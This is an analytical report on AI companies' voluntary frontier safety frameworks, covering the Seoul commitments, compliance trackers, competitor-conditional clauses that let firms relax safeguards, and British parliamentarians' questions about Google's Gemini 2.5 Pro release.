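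Soares's marks depend heavily on his view that no company can currently build such systems safely. Someone who rejects that view has little reason to accept the six Fs. Gray's criticism is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any particular view about extinction. He found little to evaluate unless a company gave an obviously bad answer. One offered up to $15,000 to people who reported flaws and another up to $20,000, and he couldn't see what to conclude from that. He concluded that a proper assessment would have to consider the companies' track records and other statements. Soares made the same point more bluntly, writing that companies' behavior matters, not the answers they send to governments.

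### What the wire story covered

The news agency PA reported the publication in a story that ran in several outlets. LBC had it online by 11:24am on 27 October. The longer version, The Independent's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push*, said that six companies had published policies in nine areas, gave Donelan's view of this, and outlined two of the recommended practices. It then discussed whether Emmanuel Macron would attend the summit and whether Britain should have invited China. It didn't describe any company's policy or mention that only one of the six had a published plan for scaling.

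A reporter filing that morning could have done little more than confirm that the documents existed. But the Cambridge and MIRI reviews came out within days, and journalists could have used them to write a second story that included a ranking. One agency's report doesn't show whether other journalists wrote that story. But the PA report would have left anyone who relied on it with much the same impression as the press release, that the companies had done what the government asked.

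### Whether publication was a reasonable goal

There is a good case for the government's request in October 2023. It had no legal power to demand the policies, and no one had agreed on what a good policy looked like. Donelan told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that a law takes about a year to pass, and that she expected the next generation of models within six months. She could get companies to publish their policies quickly, and it worked. Within a week, two groups had ranked six companies that no one could have compared properly in the summer. Ó hÉigeartaigh's review had been very critical, but he still thought the summit was a useful first step, as the title of the University of Cambridge's *The AI Summit was a promising start* indicates. He also argued that voluntary self-regulation could not be enough.

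The government may have had two further reasons for not grading the companies, though no minister gave them. It wanted companies to let AISI test their unreleased models, which they could refuse, and it would have been awkward to rank Meta last in public a few days before asking for its cooperation. A company that expects a public grade also has some reason to write less the next time.

They explain the following months less well. By December the companies had agreed to the testing, the government had its own list of practices, and fifteen outsiders had shown that checking six policies against that list took days. Officials could have published a comparison without grades, noting which practices each company had addressed. Donelan wanted the policies to push companies towards the top, and that pressure depends on people knowing which companies rank lowest.

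The UK government also needed the information for its own plans. In February 2024 it wrote that it would consider a law only if it was "not sufficiently confident" that companies would implement voluntary measures effectively. In the same passage, it warned that competition between companies called for vigilance about "meaningful compliance". Judging whether companies were implementing their policies would first require establishing what the policies committed them to, and the government didn't say in that passage who would do that.

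## May 2024 to February 2025: the Seoul promises and the Paris deadline

On 21 May 2024, at the start of a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed the UK government's next voluntary measure, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The seven companies that replied to Donelan in 2023 had each done so in their own way, but these sixteen agreed to a single text with a deadline.

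### What the companies promised

The central promise was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France would host in February 2025. In the full text, which AGORA reproduces, eight numbered paragraphs describe what the companies would do. These are the promises that bear most on the content of a framework:

- Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them. It would explain how it had chosen the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations.
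- It would define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate".
- In the extreme, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.
- It would tell the public how it was carrying this out, except where that would increase risk or give away too many commercial secrets. It would still share the withheld details with trusted actors.

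The promise to halt sounds strong, and the UK Government featured it prominently in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the press release announcing the agreement. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise there, adding that regulation would have to accompany the commitments. But each company wrote its own thresholds, and could make them so high or loose that it would never have to halt anything. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times in the commitments' eight paragraphs, three of them about what companies would take from outsiders or share with them.

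Under the text, a company's home government is the government of the country where it is headquartered. Nine of the sixteen companies were American and none was British. Google DeepMind is in London, but it did not count as British because its parent company is in California. British officials had helped collect the promises, but they had no special claim to the details that companies kept from the public. They could see those details only if companies chose to treat them as trusted actors.

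Four more companies signed later: Magic and NVIDIA from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The UK government added new signatories to its page for the commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit began.

### What an outsider could verify

The promises differ a good deal in how easily anyone can check them.

| Promise | Evidence needed | Check |
|---|---|---|
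| Publish a framework before Paris | The company's website | Existence |
| Set out thresholds, with reasons and examples | The framework's text | Coverage |
| Set them where the risk really becomes intolerable | The text and expert knowledge of the risk | Adequacy |
| Take input from governments | Records of what each side said | Adherence |
| Halt if the risk cannot be kept below the thresholds | Test results and internal decisions | Adherence |

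Only the promise to publish a framework had a deadline. The commitments did not name anyone to decide whether a document counted as a framework, whether its thresholds were good enough, or whether a company had kept to them.

The Seoul commitments cover only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and several signatories were some way behind. Such a company could argue that it had no dangerous model to set thresholds for. The promise to publish contains no explicit exception for these companies, but no one was responsible for deciding whether it applied to them.

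The companies also reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained the changes publicly, and many later changed them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An official who checked only whether each company still had a framework would have missed these changes.

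*New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a May 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the agreement possibly the best one could hope for short of companies signing up to a specific policy. But its author complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them. The discussion the author had heard was that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies didn't. The author warned that people might not notice if a company published a basically meaningless framework. This is one person's impression, but it was written before the deadline, so it wasn't influenced by hindsight.

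### The San Francisco conference

Officials did work on the frameworks' content between the two summits, mostly in private. In September 2024 the UK Government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* announced that AISI would co-host a conference in San Francisco on 21 and 22 November with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation then based in Oxford. Peter Kyle, who had replaced Donelan as Technology Secretary, said the discussions would show companies where and how they could strengthen their safety plans.

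The call for papers reproduced in AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* addressed the content of frameworks, not just their existence. AISI asked how companies defined their thresholds, how anyone could assess whether a threshold was adequate, and who should set thresholds. It asked what companies should tell the public and what they should tell only governments. An adequacy check has to answer these questions, and AISI was putting them to the people writing the frameworks. It also invited signatories to present their frameworks, including unfinished drafts, for feedback.

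An outsider made two freedom of information requests about who would attend to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), of which AISI is part. In its *Response* (2024) to the first, DSIT said the conference was mainly for employees of the signatory companies who were working on the commitments, with specialist researchers as a secondary audience. It withheld the invitees' names as personal data. In its next *Response* (2024), DSIT called the event "a closed one" and listed the organisations whose researchers it had in mind. They range from METR and RAND to the AI Now Institute, the EU AI Office and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The list includes no news outlet and no Korean or French government body, although Korea had co-hosted the summit where companies made the commitments and France would host the one where they fell due. DSIT was still considering further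 invitations at the time.

According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), 100 people attended, speakers presented 51 accepted papers, and the participants reached "several areas of consensus", which GovAI doesn't identify in the report. AISI had said it intended to publish lightly edited proceedings containing most of the submissions. No such collection is easy to find, though authors were free to publish their own papers.

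The public got the questions, the number of papers and a list of organisations, but not any drafts companies showed or the criticisms they received. The feedback GovAI gave some companies directly on their frameworks is also private.

A decent argument for working this way is that companies are more willing to show an unfinished threshold to people who won't quote it, and that criticism before publication can still change the text. The frameworks that appeared in February may be better as a result. But readers of the published versions can't tell whether an expert had told a company in November that a threshold was too high, so they can't tell which companies ignored good advice.

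Alaga and colleagues at GovAI had published their rubric in September, so a tool for public grading was available by then. It had six quality tiers for each criterion, though they conceded that the tiers might be hard to tell apart. Few people were qualified to apply it, but a good share of them were presumably in San Francisco. Even so, neither host appears to have published a grade for any company.

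### What AISI published

AISI's guidance on frameworks came out on 5 February, five days before the summit. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) summarises in 38 pages what companies, governments and researchers then thought about writing an effective framework. It covers how a company identifies and assesses risks, reduces them, and governs the process. A company that had waited for the paper would have had very little time to use it, though AISI may well have passed on the main points earlier.

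AISI also promoted safety cases as a way of checking a particular model against a framework. The developer makes a precise claim about what "safe" means for that model, gathers evidence, and argues that the evidence supports the claim. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a process in which the writer sends the case to a red team, which looks for flaws in it. The red team either returns the case with objections or passes it to whoever decides whether to release the model, who can also send it back.

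A safety case could make an adherence check much more informative, because a reviewer could attack the company's argument directly instead of reconstructing it from emails. The AISI researchers thought safety cases were most useful inside companies for now, though companies might later share them with outsiders or publish them in some form. They also admitted that nobody yet knew how to write a full and correct one. The open problems included how to specify the main claim and how to measure confidence in an argument. Buhl, Sett and colleagues were slightly more hopeful in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), writing that developers could already produce rudimentary cases from existing frameworks but would probably need significant research breakthroughs to do the same for future systems.

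Shared thresholds would also have helped, since officials could have compared each company's thresholds with them. At Seoul, ministers from 27 nations had agreed to develop some. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung, AISI's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that AISI was working with industry, academics and other governments to "flesh out specific thresholds". AISI had by then evaluated 16 models, but it could not publish all the results because they often contained sensitive material. AISI might have given a very good answer to a company that asked whether its threshold was sensible, but when the frameworks came out, the public had no official threshold to compare the companies' thresholds with.

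### The deadline in Paris

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, widened it to include innovation and investment, and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had led the Cambridge review of the 2023 policies, wrote about it in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He wrote that one purpose of the summits had been to give leading companies a place to present and improve their frameworks. In Paris, he wrote, participating organisations hastily arranged the presentations on company frameworks offsite, in hotels around the city, and discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room.

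Ó hÉigeartaigh was hardly neutral, since he was a disappointed supporter of the process that began at Bletchley and GovAI had recently invited him to join its board. But his account of where the sessions took place is specific and doesn't depend on his opinion of the summit. He says companies did present frameworks in Paris that week, but in places where journalists who stayed at the main venue would have missed them on the day the promises fell due.

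The American vice president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Most of the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments were American, and they were supposed to consult their home government about thresholds. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the Paris declaration. Baroness Twycross (2025), a British minister, later explained in a letter to a member of the House of Lords that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance".

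The UK government doesn't appear to have published which companies met the deadline. Its page for the commitments lists the signatories but doesn't record whether they complied. In July 2025, a parliamentarian asked how ministers would make sure that companies honoured the promises. Feryal Clark replied in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the government expected signatories to honour them and that AISI was discussing frameworks with all major developers. She didn't name any company that had complied or failed to, and she didn't say whether Google had complied when asked about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, writing for AISI, reported that "over 11" frameworks had been released but didn't list them.

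It is less certain that Korea and France were equally silent. But when the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, described compliance in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, it relied on a tracker that a small American non-profit had built. It would probably have used an official tally if it had known of one.

### Ten that published and ten that fell short

The non-profit, the Midas Project, monitors technology companies and campaigns for safer AI development. In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, it checked each of the original sixteen signatories against the text they had signed. The Midas Project (2025) announced on 19 February that ten of the sixteen had failed to fulfil every component in public. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

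People usually quote a more flattering figure. METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by March 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counts "at least 12" that had published or announced one. According to the report, more than half of the frameworks dated from 2025. In May 2024 only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were well known for having one, so the deadline very probably prompted several companies to write something.

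Both figures can be right. They differ partly because they cover different companies. The twelve include Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the original sixteen. METR's index breaks down who had published as follows.

| | Original 16 | All 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 10 | 12 |
| Published a document that METR noted separately (IBM, Samsung) | 2 | 2 |
| Published no framework | 4 | 6 |

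The rest of the difference comes from what each count checked. Ten of the original sixteen companies had published a framework and ten had missed something they promised, but the two groups are not the same ten companies. ITU reports that the tracker found six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. It seems likely, but isn't certain, that the six that fell short are the six for which METR found no qualifying framework. If so, the ten that published are the six that fully met the commitments and the four that partly met them, and the Midas Project's ten are those four plus the six without a framework. Of the original signatories, 63% pass a check for existence and 38% pass the tracker's fuller check.

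The four original signatories with no framework were Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. Mistral's home country, France, was hosting the summit. Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman had said in the Seoul press release that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. Inflection had published a short policy before Bletchley, which the British government had counted, but METR did not count it as a framework. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and eight of the twenty signatories had still not kept the promise. Those eight include IBM and Samsung, which the earlier count treated as having frameworks, so even checks of whether a framework exists can produce different results.

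The Midas Project also graded how adequate the frameworks were, and it graded harshly. Even the companies that had covered everything got no better than a B-minus, and the group described the risk thresholds as vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited many of the frameworks with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. These grades are a campaigning group's opinions, and another grader might be kinder or harsher, as Stelling and colleagues showed later in 2025 when they scored all twelve frameworks by a different method.

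Whether a framework covers the commitments is less a matter of opinion than how good it is, but careful readers could disagree about coverage too. METR's table from March 2025 listed six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) as having thresholds and conditions for halting both deployment and development. The Midas Project's tracker also found that six companies had fully met the commitments, but Meta wasn't one of them, because it hadn't fulfilled every component. Both could be right, since METR was looking for common elements and the Midas Project for everything in the Seoul text. Meta could cite METR's table as evidence that it had kept its promise and a critic could cite the tracker in reply, but the governments had appointed nobody to decide who was right.

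## 2025: clauses that let a company relax if a rival does, and who reported them

On 15 April 2025, two months after the Paris summit, OpenAI replaced its safety framework with a version that lets it lower its safeguards if a rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic already had a clause of this kind, and Google DeepMind had published one in February. A company that lowers its safeguards under such a clause is still following its framework.

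### OpenAI's clause

The clause is in the "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping people with basic training make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

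If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has built or released a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards, it may reduce the safeguards it requires in that area. It accepts four conditions:

- OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.
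- It must share information that supports this comparison.

These conditions do constrain OpenAI, but the company itself judges whether it has met them, and it doesn't quantify "meaningfully". It could also remain more protective than a rival with weak safeguards. For example, a filter that stops 20% of dangerous requests would be enough if the rival's stops 10%. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and may do so without the group. The board can reverse the decision.

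OpenAI used a shorter version of the clause in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" but didn't say what they would be more protective than. The announcement also mentions only a rival that releases a model, whereas the clause covers a rival that has developed one, even without releasing it.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's safeguards less visibly. When the safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. Another company's careless release could therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient, without OpenAI invoking the clause or having to meet its four conditions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, so a careful reader might still notice.

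A rival's release can change how OpenAI handles a model that meets the biological threshold, but not whether the model meets it, because OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI has since published a *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal obligations, but still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

### Similar wording at other companies

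The GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks took rivals' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. The explicit clauses differ a good deal, and Meta gets a similar effect without such a clause.

| Framework | Trigger | What may change | Who decides | Must the public be told? |
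|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards in that area | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | Yes |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world | Required safeguards | Board | Yes, in the updated policy |
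| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other companies do not adopt similar protocols | Adoption of the protocols | Clause names nobody | Clause does not require it |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Similar models have weaker protection | Safeguards on release, and security | Internal governance body, for safeguards on release | No specific duty |
| Meta, February 2025 | Other models already offer the same help | Whether a model reaches a threshold | Leadership team | No specific duty |

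Anthropic's clause was originally narrow. In 2023 the company wrote that it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", in which a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it replaced this with a broader footnote, which remained in version 2.2 of its policy in May 2025. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival had already created a serious risk, reasoning that its own contribution would then be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in pressing the US government to regulate.

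Anthropic promises in its clause to lobby for regulation, which OpenAI does not. But Anthropic's clause sets no minimum level of safeguards, so Anthropic could end up with weaker safeguards than the rival it was responding to. The clause is in a footnote and is easy to overlook. In the 2026 rewrite of its policy, Anthropic described the earlier version as reducing risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did, although the footnote allowed an exception.

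Google wrote in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. This condition can apply even if no one has built a dangerous model. Google could arguably have invoked it on the day of publication, since several signatories of the Seoul commitments had no framework.

Google removed that sentence in September, in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), but kept a version of the clause in different words. It now counts rivals' capabilities and safeguards when it decides whether the risk of a release is acceptable, and notes that if similar models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Google also changed when it may lower its security. The February example was a model no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.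 The September version compares the model with publicly available ones that have weaker security, whether or not they have done any harm.

At Meta, rivals can affect the threshold itself. Meta (2025) promises to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's attack scenarios if the company cannot reduce the risk. It defines "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, asks in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* whether a model still meets that definition if another model could do the same.

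Meta's lower thresholds depend on "uplift", the extra help a model gives. Meta describes experiments that compare people who have the model with a control group that has only existing resources, including existing AI models. Suppose, using invented figures, that volunteers complete 60% of the steps in a dangerous protocol with Meta's model and 20% without any AI. The uplift is 40 percentage points, and Meta holds the model back. A rival then releases a model with which volunteers complete 58%. If the control group may use the rival's model, the uplift falls to two points, and Meta's model could move from "do not release" to "release" without becoming any safer and without Meta invoking a clause.

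METR records that Amazon counts only the help a model gives beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which could include rivals' models. Microsoft compares its models with currently available open-weight models, which anyone can download. xAI's threshold, by contrast, stays the same whatever its competitors release. The company promises to deploy a model only if the model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

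### When two companies each have a clause

Two hypothetical companies, Arden and Brook, have equally capable models. Each promises to block 99% of requests for help with weapons, and each has a clause like OpenAI's. While both keep that promise, neither can relax its safeguards, because the other's are comparable. Then a third company, Corvo, releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50% of those requests.

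1. Arden tests Corvo's model and confirms the gap. It decides that a small change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announces that it will now block 70%.
2. Brook cites Corvo's release as well and drops to 60%. It doesn't have to match Arden, because it only has to stay above the developer it cites.
3. Arden is now losing customers to Brook, so it cites Corvo again and drops to 55%.

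One release has loosened both policies, and each company can say it met every condition. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could similarly lead many companies to lower their safeguards at once.

The floor limits the damage, but only if companies estimate each other's levels accurately. Each company then has to stay above the true level of some other company, so none can set a new low, and Arden and Brook can't go below Corvo's 50%. But if Arden wrongly believes that Corvo blocks 40%, it may drop to 45%. Brook can then cite Arden, which lowers Brook's floor from 50% to 45%.

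A mistake can also start the process, even if no company is careless. Suppose Corvo doesn't exist and Brook still blocks 99%, but Arden thinks Brook blocks 80% because Brook keeps some of its filters secret. Arden drops to 85%. Brook then correctly observes that Arden's safeguards are weaker than its own promise, and it can drop to 86%.

Such mistakes are likely. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards before determining whether the model needed them. Assessing a rival's model is harder, since companies keep some safeguards confidential and a model's answers don't reveal all of them. Companies can sometimes help assess each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they collaborated on safety evaluations.

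Anthropic's wording, which sets no floor, could also weaken the floors in other companies' clauses. Suppose Brook has a clause like Anthropic's. After Corvo's release, Brook could drop to 30%, and Arden could then cite Brook instead of Corvo and go down to 31%.

Brook could also act on a forecast, because Anthropic's trigger includes a rival that is about to pass a threshold. If Brook heard a false rumour that Arden was preparing a poorly protected model, it might lower its own safeguards, and Arden could then cite a real example. Anthropic's rules require board approval and an updated public policy before any change takes effect. These steps would slow Brook down and might expose the mistake, but the published change would also give Arden the confirmation it needed.

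Some conditions would stop the chain and others would only slow it:

- **A fixed minimum.** If Arden and Brook each promised never to block less than 95%, Corvo's release could cost them at most four percentage points.
- **Independent testing of the rival's model.** This would prevent false starts, but it wouldn't help with Corvo, whose safeguards really are weak.
- **A limit on total risk.** OpenAI's condition about overall risk could work if the company counted how its rivals would probably respond. If it counts only its own step, a series of small steps can pass. Six companies that each add 4% to the original risk, with anything below 5% treated as negligible, add 24% between them.
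- **A duty to restore the safeguards.** Corvo might fix its model a month later. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wrote into its clause that it would then return to its earlier level.

Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let companies collectively weaken their standards. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, has raised the possibility of "risk creep". But its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) still uses marginal risk, arguing that frameworks are especially valuable where a model adds danger beyond what existing tools provide.

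### Who reported the clauses

TechCrunch's *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported OpenAI's clause in its headline and opening the day it was announced, and quoted the conditions from OpenAI's announcement. Fortune (2025) covered the clause the next day as a further criticism of the new framework, after discussing OpenAI's decision to stop treating persuasion as one of the framework's risks. The Fortune article included a response from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

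*OpenAI says it could 'adjust' AI model safeguards* (2025), a news story from 18 April, also led with the clause and mentioned that OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned the clause midway through, along with the condition that overall risk must not increase. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* put the clause near the top and reported OpenAI's assurance that it would be cautious.

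At least some journalists reported on what a framework allowed, and they picked one of its most important provisions. OpenAI had made this easy by including the clause in a short list of changes. TechCrunch, Fortune and the 18 April story all quoted the same sentence from the announcement, although Fortune and the 18 April story attributed it to the framework, where the wording is different. The reporters may well have read both documents, but the sentence they quoted doesn't show that a rival could trigger the clause just by developing a model.

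The other companies' provisions were harder to find. Anthropic's was in a footnote and Meta's depends on definitions in an appendix, but some specialists found them. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the October 2024 version, quoted Anthropic's footnote. A year after that version, Williams and colleagues compared the wording at all six companies.

It is unclear whether any official or legislator publicly raised one of these clauses in 2025, though rule-makers had at least dealt with a version of the practice. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice appears to let companies take openly available models into account when deciding how well to secure their own. They found it less clear whether a company could use the same reasoning to weaken its other safeguards.

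### Whether the clauses empty the promise

OpenAI and Anthropic defend their clauses with much the same argument. If people can already get instructions for making a weapon from a rival's model, safeguards on other models prevent little. Those safeguards can still block legitimate biologists along with would-be attackers, and customers may move to the less careful company, which would then have more money for its next model.

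This argument is most convincing for theft. If anyone can download an equally capable model for free, a thief gains very little by stealing a company's model, so the company could reasonably spend less on guarding it.

This argument is less convincing for a product with many users. Williams and colleagues note that some harms, such as bad health advice, probably grow with the number of people exposed. A large company that copied a small rival's weak safeguards could therefore add a lot of risk. People can also combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone.

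Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison is imperfect because an airline's precautions protect its own passengers even when other airlines are unsafe, whereas one careless AI developer can undo much of the protection that others provide against biological weapons.

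The clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to halt if a model's risks stayed intolerable. They let a company consider instead how much risk it would add. Every company could then accurately call its own contribution small while the total became intolerable.

The best remaining defence of these clauses is that they are honest. A company under enough pressure may break an unconditional promise anyway, and it is useful to know that in advance. Williams and Freund made this argument about Anthropic's 2026 policy, preferring candour about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses also require the company to announce when it relaxes its safeguards, which is an advantage over the comparisons that Google and Meta build into their ordinary decisions.

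But a company can be candid without giving itself permission to relax its safeguards. It could promise to keep them, admit that it might fail under pressure, and announce any failure. If it did fail, it would have to defend a broken promise to its customers and critics, and perhaps to a court if the law required it to follow its framework. Under a competitor-conditional clause, relaxing the same safeguards would count as compliance.

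## 2025 and 2026: British parliamentarians ask whether the promises were kept

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card (also called a model card) on 25 March 2025, the month after it revised its safety framework. Over the next five months, journalists and a campaign group accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and MPs asked ministers for their view of the accusation.

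### The missing system card

Google described the release as "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that such releases were a limited way to collect feedback, and that Google would publish a model card when the model went into production. But Google had already opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME. The Seoul commitments require companies to assess risks before "deploying" a model but don't define the word, so Google could argue that it hadn't deployed the model yet.

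On 9 April, Fortune published *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), which compared the release with promises Google had made at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year, and at Seoul. The White House promise was the most specific, since Google had agreed to publish a report on every major release that advanced the state of the art. Nolan and Kahn also asked whether AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model. Google's spokesperson said that the company had done its own tests before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but didn't say whether either body had tested it. Nolan and Kahn noted that not answering might itself break the Seoul promise to explain what part governments play in assessing a model's risks.

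This was an adherence check, which two reporters carried out using only some published promises and a few emailed questions. It established what Google would and wouldn't tell the public, but not whether the company had tested the model properly.

Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" in Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. He suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its tests, but said it might be holding back results until the full launch. Google said that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

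Google then expanded the card, and the version of 9 May, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), contains much that a legislator could have asked about. The model had not reached any of the framework's thresholds, but it had set off an early warning for one on help with cyberattacks. Google wrote that it was putting a response plan in place, with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. It also said that outsiders had tested the model for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it didn't name them and reported only its own results, even though its staff had run no open-ended assessment of chemical risks.

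### Three questions and almost one answer

MPs put three written questions about the Seoul commitments to DSIT between 24 June and 2 July 2025. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, had used *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* to call a protest over Gemini 2.5 Pro for 30 June. The campaign may well have prompted the questions, though nothing in their wording shows it.

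The first MP asked whether the Technology Secretary would hold discussions with Google about its compliance. In her reply of 2 July, Clark (2025), in *Google*, made three points:

- The government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements.
- AISI had ongoing discussions with all major developers, including Google DeepMind, about putting their frameworks into practice.
- The government welcomed Google's "recently published framework", which gave priority to the risk of deception by AI models, and the company's plans to publish safety cases.

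As an answer to that question, this is tolerable. It tells the MP that discussions were happening, if not that they covered the commitments.

The second question asked what assessment the minister had made of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 7 July, Clark's second answer on *Google* (2025) repeated her first answer word for word, including a misprint ("ongoing discussions will all major developers"). She didn't say whether Google had complied or whether the government had made any assessment, and she didn't mention the model or its system card. The third question, about the signatories in general, got the same text without the paragraph on Google.

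Only Clark's praise for the framework touches on what Google had written. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google published no new version between February and September 2025, so she must have meant the February version, then about five months old. Somebody in the department evidently knew it well enough to pick out a risk it covered, which is some evidence that the department reviewed the content, though selectively. Clark didn't mention that version's competitor-conditional clause.

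A framework from February couldn't show what Google did in March. The MP had asked for a check on adherence, but the minister replied with a favourable remark about coverage.

DSIT must have known at least one of the disputed facts. AISI was part of the department, so officials could ask their colleagues whether and when it had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. AISI may have promised Google confidentiality, and it depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models, so the department had reasons to say nothing. But Clark could have said that she was unable to comment, which would have told the MP more.

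### The letter to Demis Hassabis

Sixty parliamentarians wrote to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on 29 August 2025, accusing the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now carries 63 names. The signatories come from more than ten parties and include Des Browne, a former Defence Secretary, but only 14 are MPs. Another 22 sit in the House of Lords and 27 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. PauseAI organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed MPs to ask them to sign.

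The signatories cited paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments by number and quoted phrases from paragraphs I and VII. They complained of a missing document, weak content and a broken promise. The text of the commitments supports some of these complaints more strongly than others.

| Complaint | Kind | Support in the Seoul text |
|---|---|---|
| No safety report came with the release | Missing document | Weak. Paragraph VII promises public transparency but sets no date |
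| The first system card was "minimal", with no real detail on outside tests | Weak content | Partial. Neither VII nor VIII says how much detail is enough |
| Google would not tell journalists whether government agencies had tested the model | Broken promise | Strongest. Paragraph VIII promises to explain how outsiders, including governments, are involved |

The organisers seem to have seen the difference. PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accuses Google of breaking the "spirit" of paragraph I but of "explicitly" violating paragraph VIII. Even the second charge is open to argument, because a company could read paragraph VIII as requiring a general account of how it works with outsiders, not a list of testers for each model. The signatories wanted that list and the exact timing of the tests. They also asked Google to treat any publicly accessible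 model as deployed and to publish a timetable for future safety reports. These requests are sensible, but they go further than what Google had signed.

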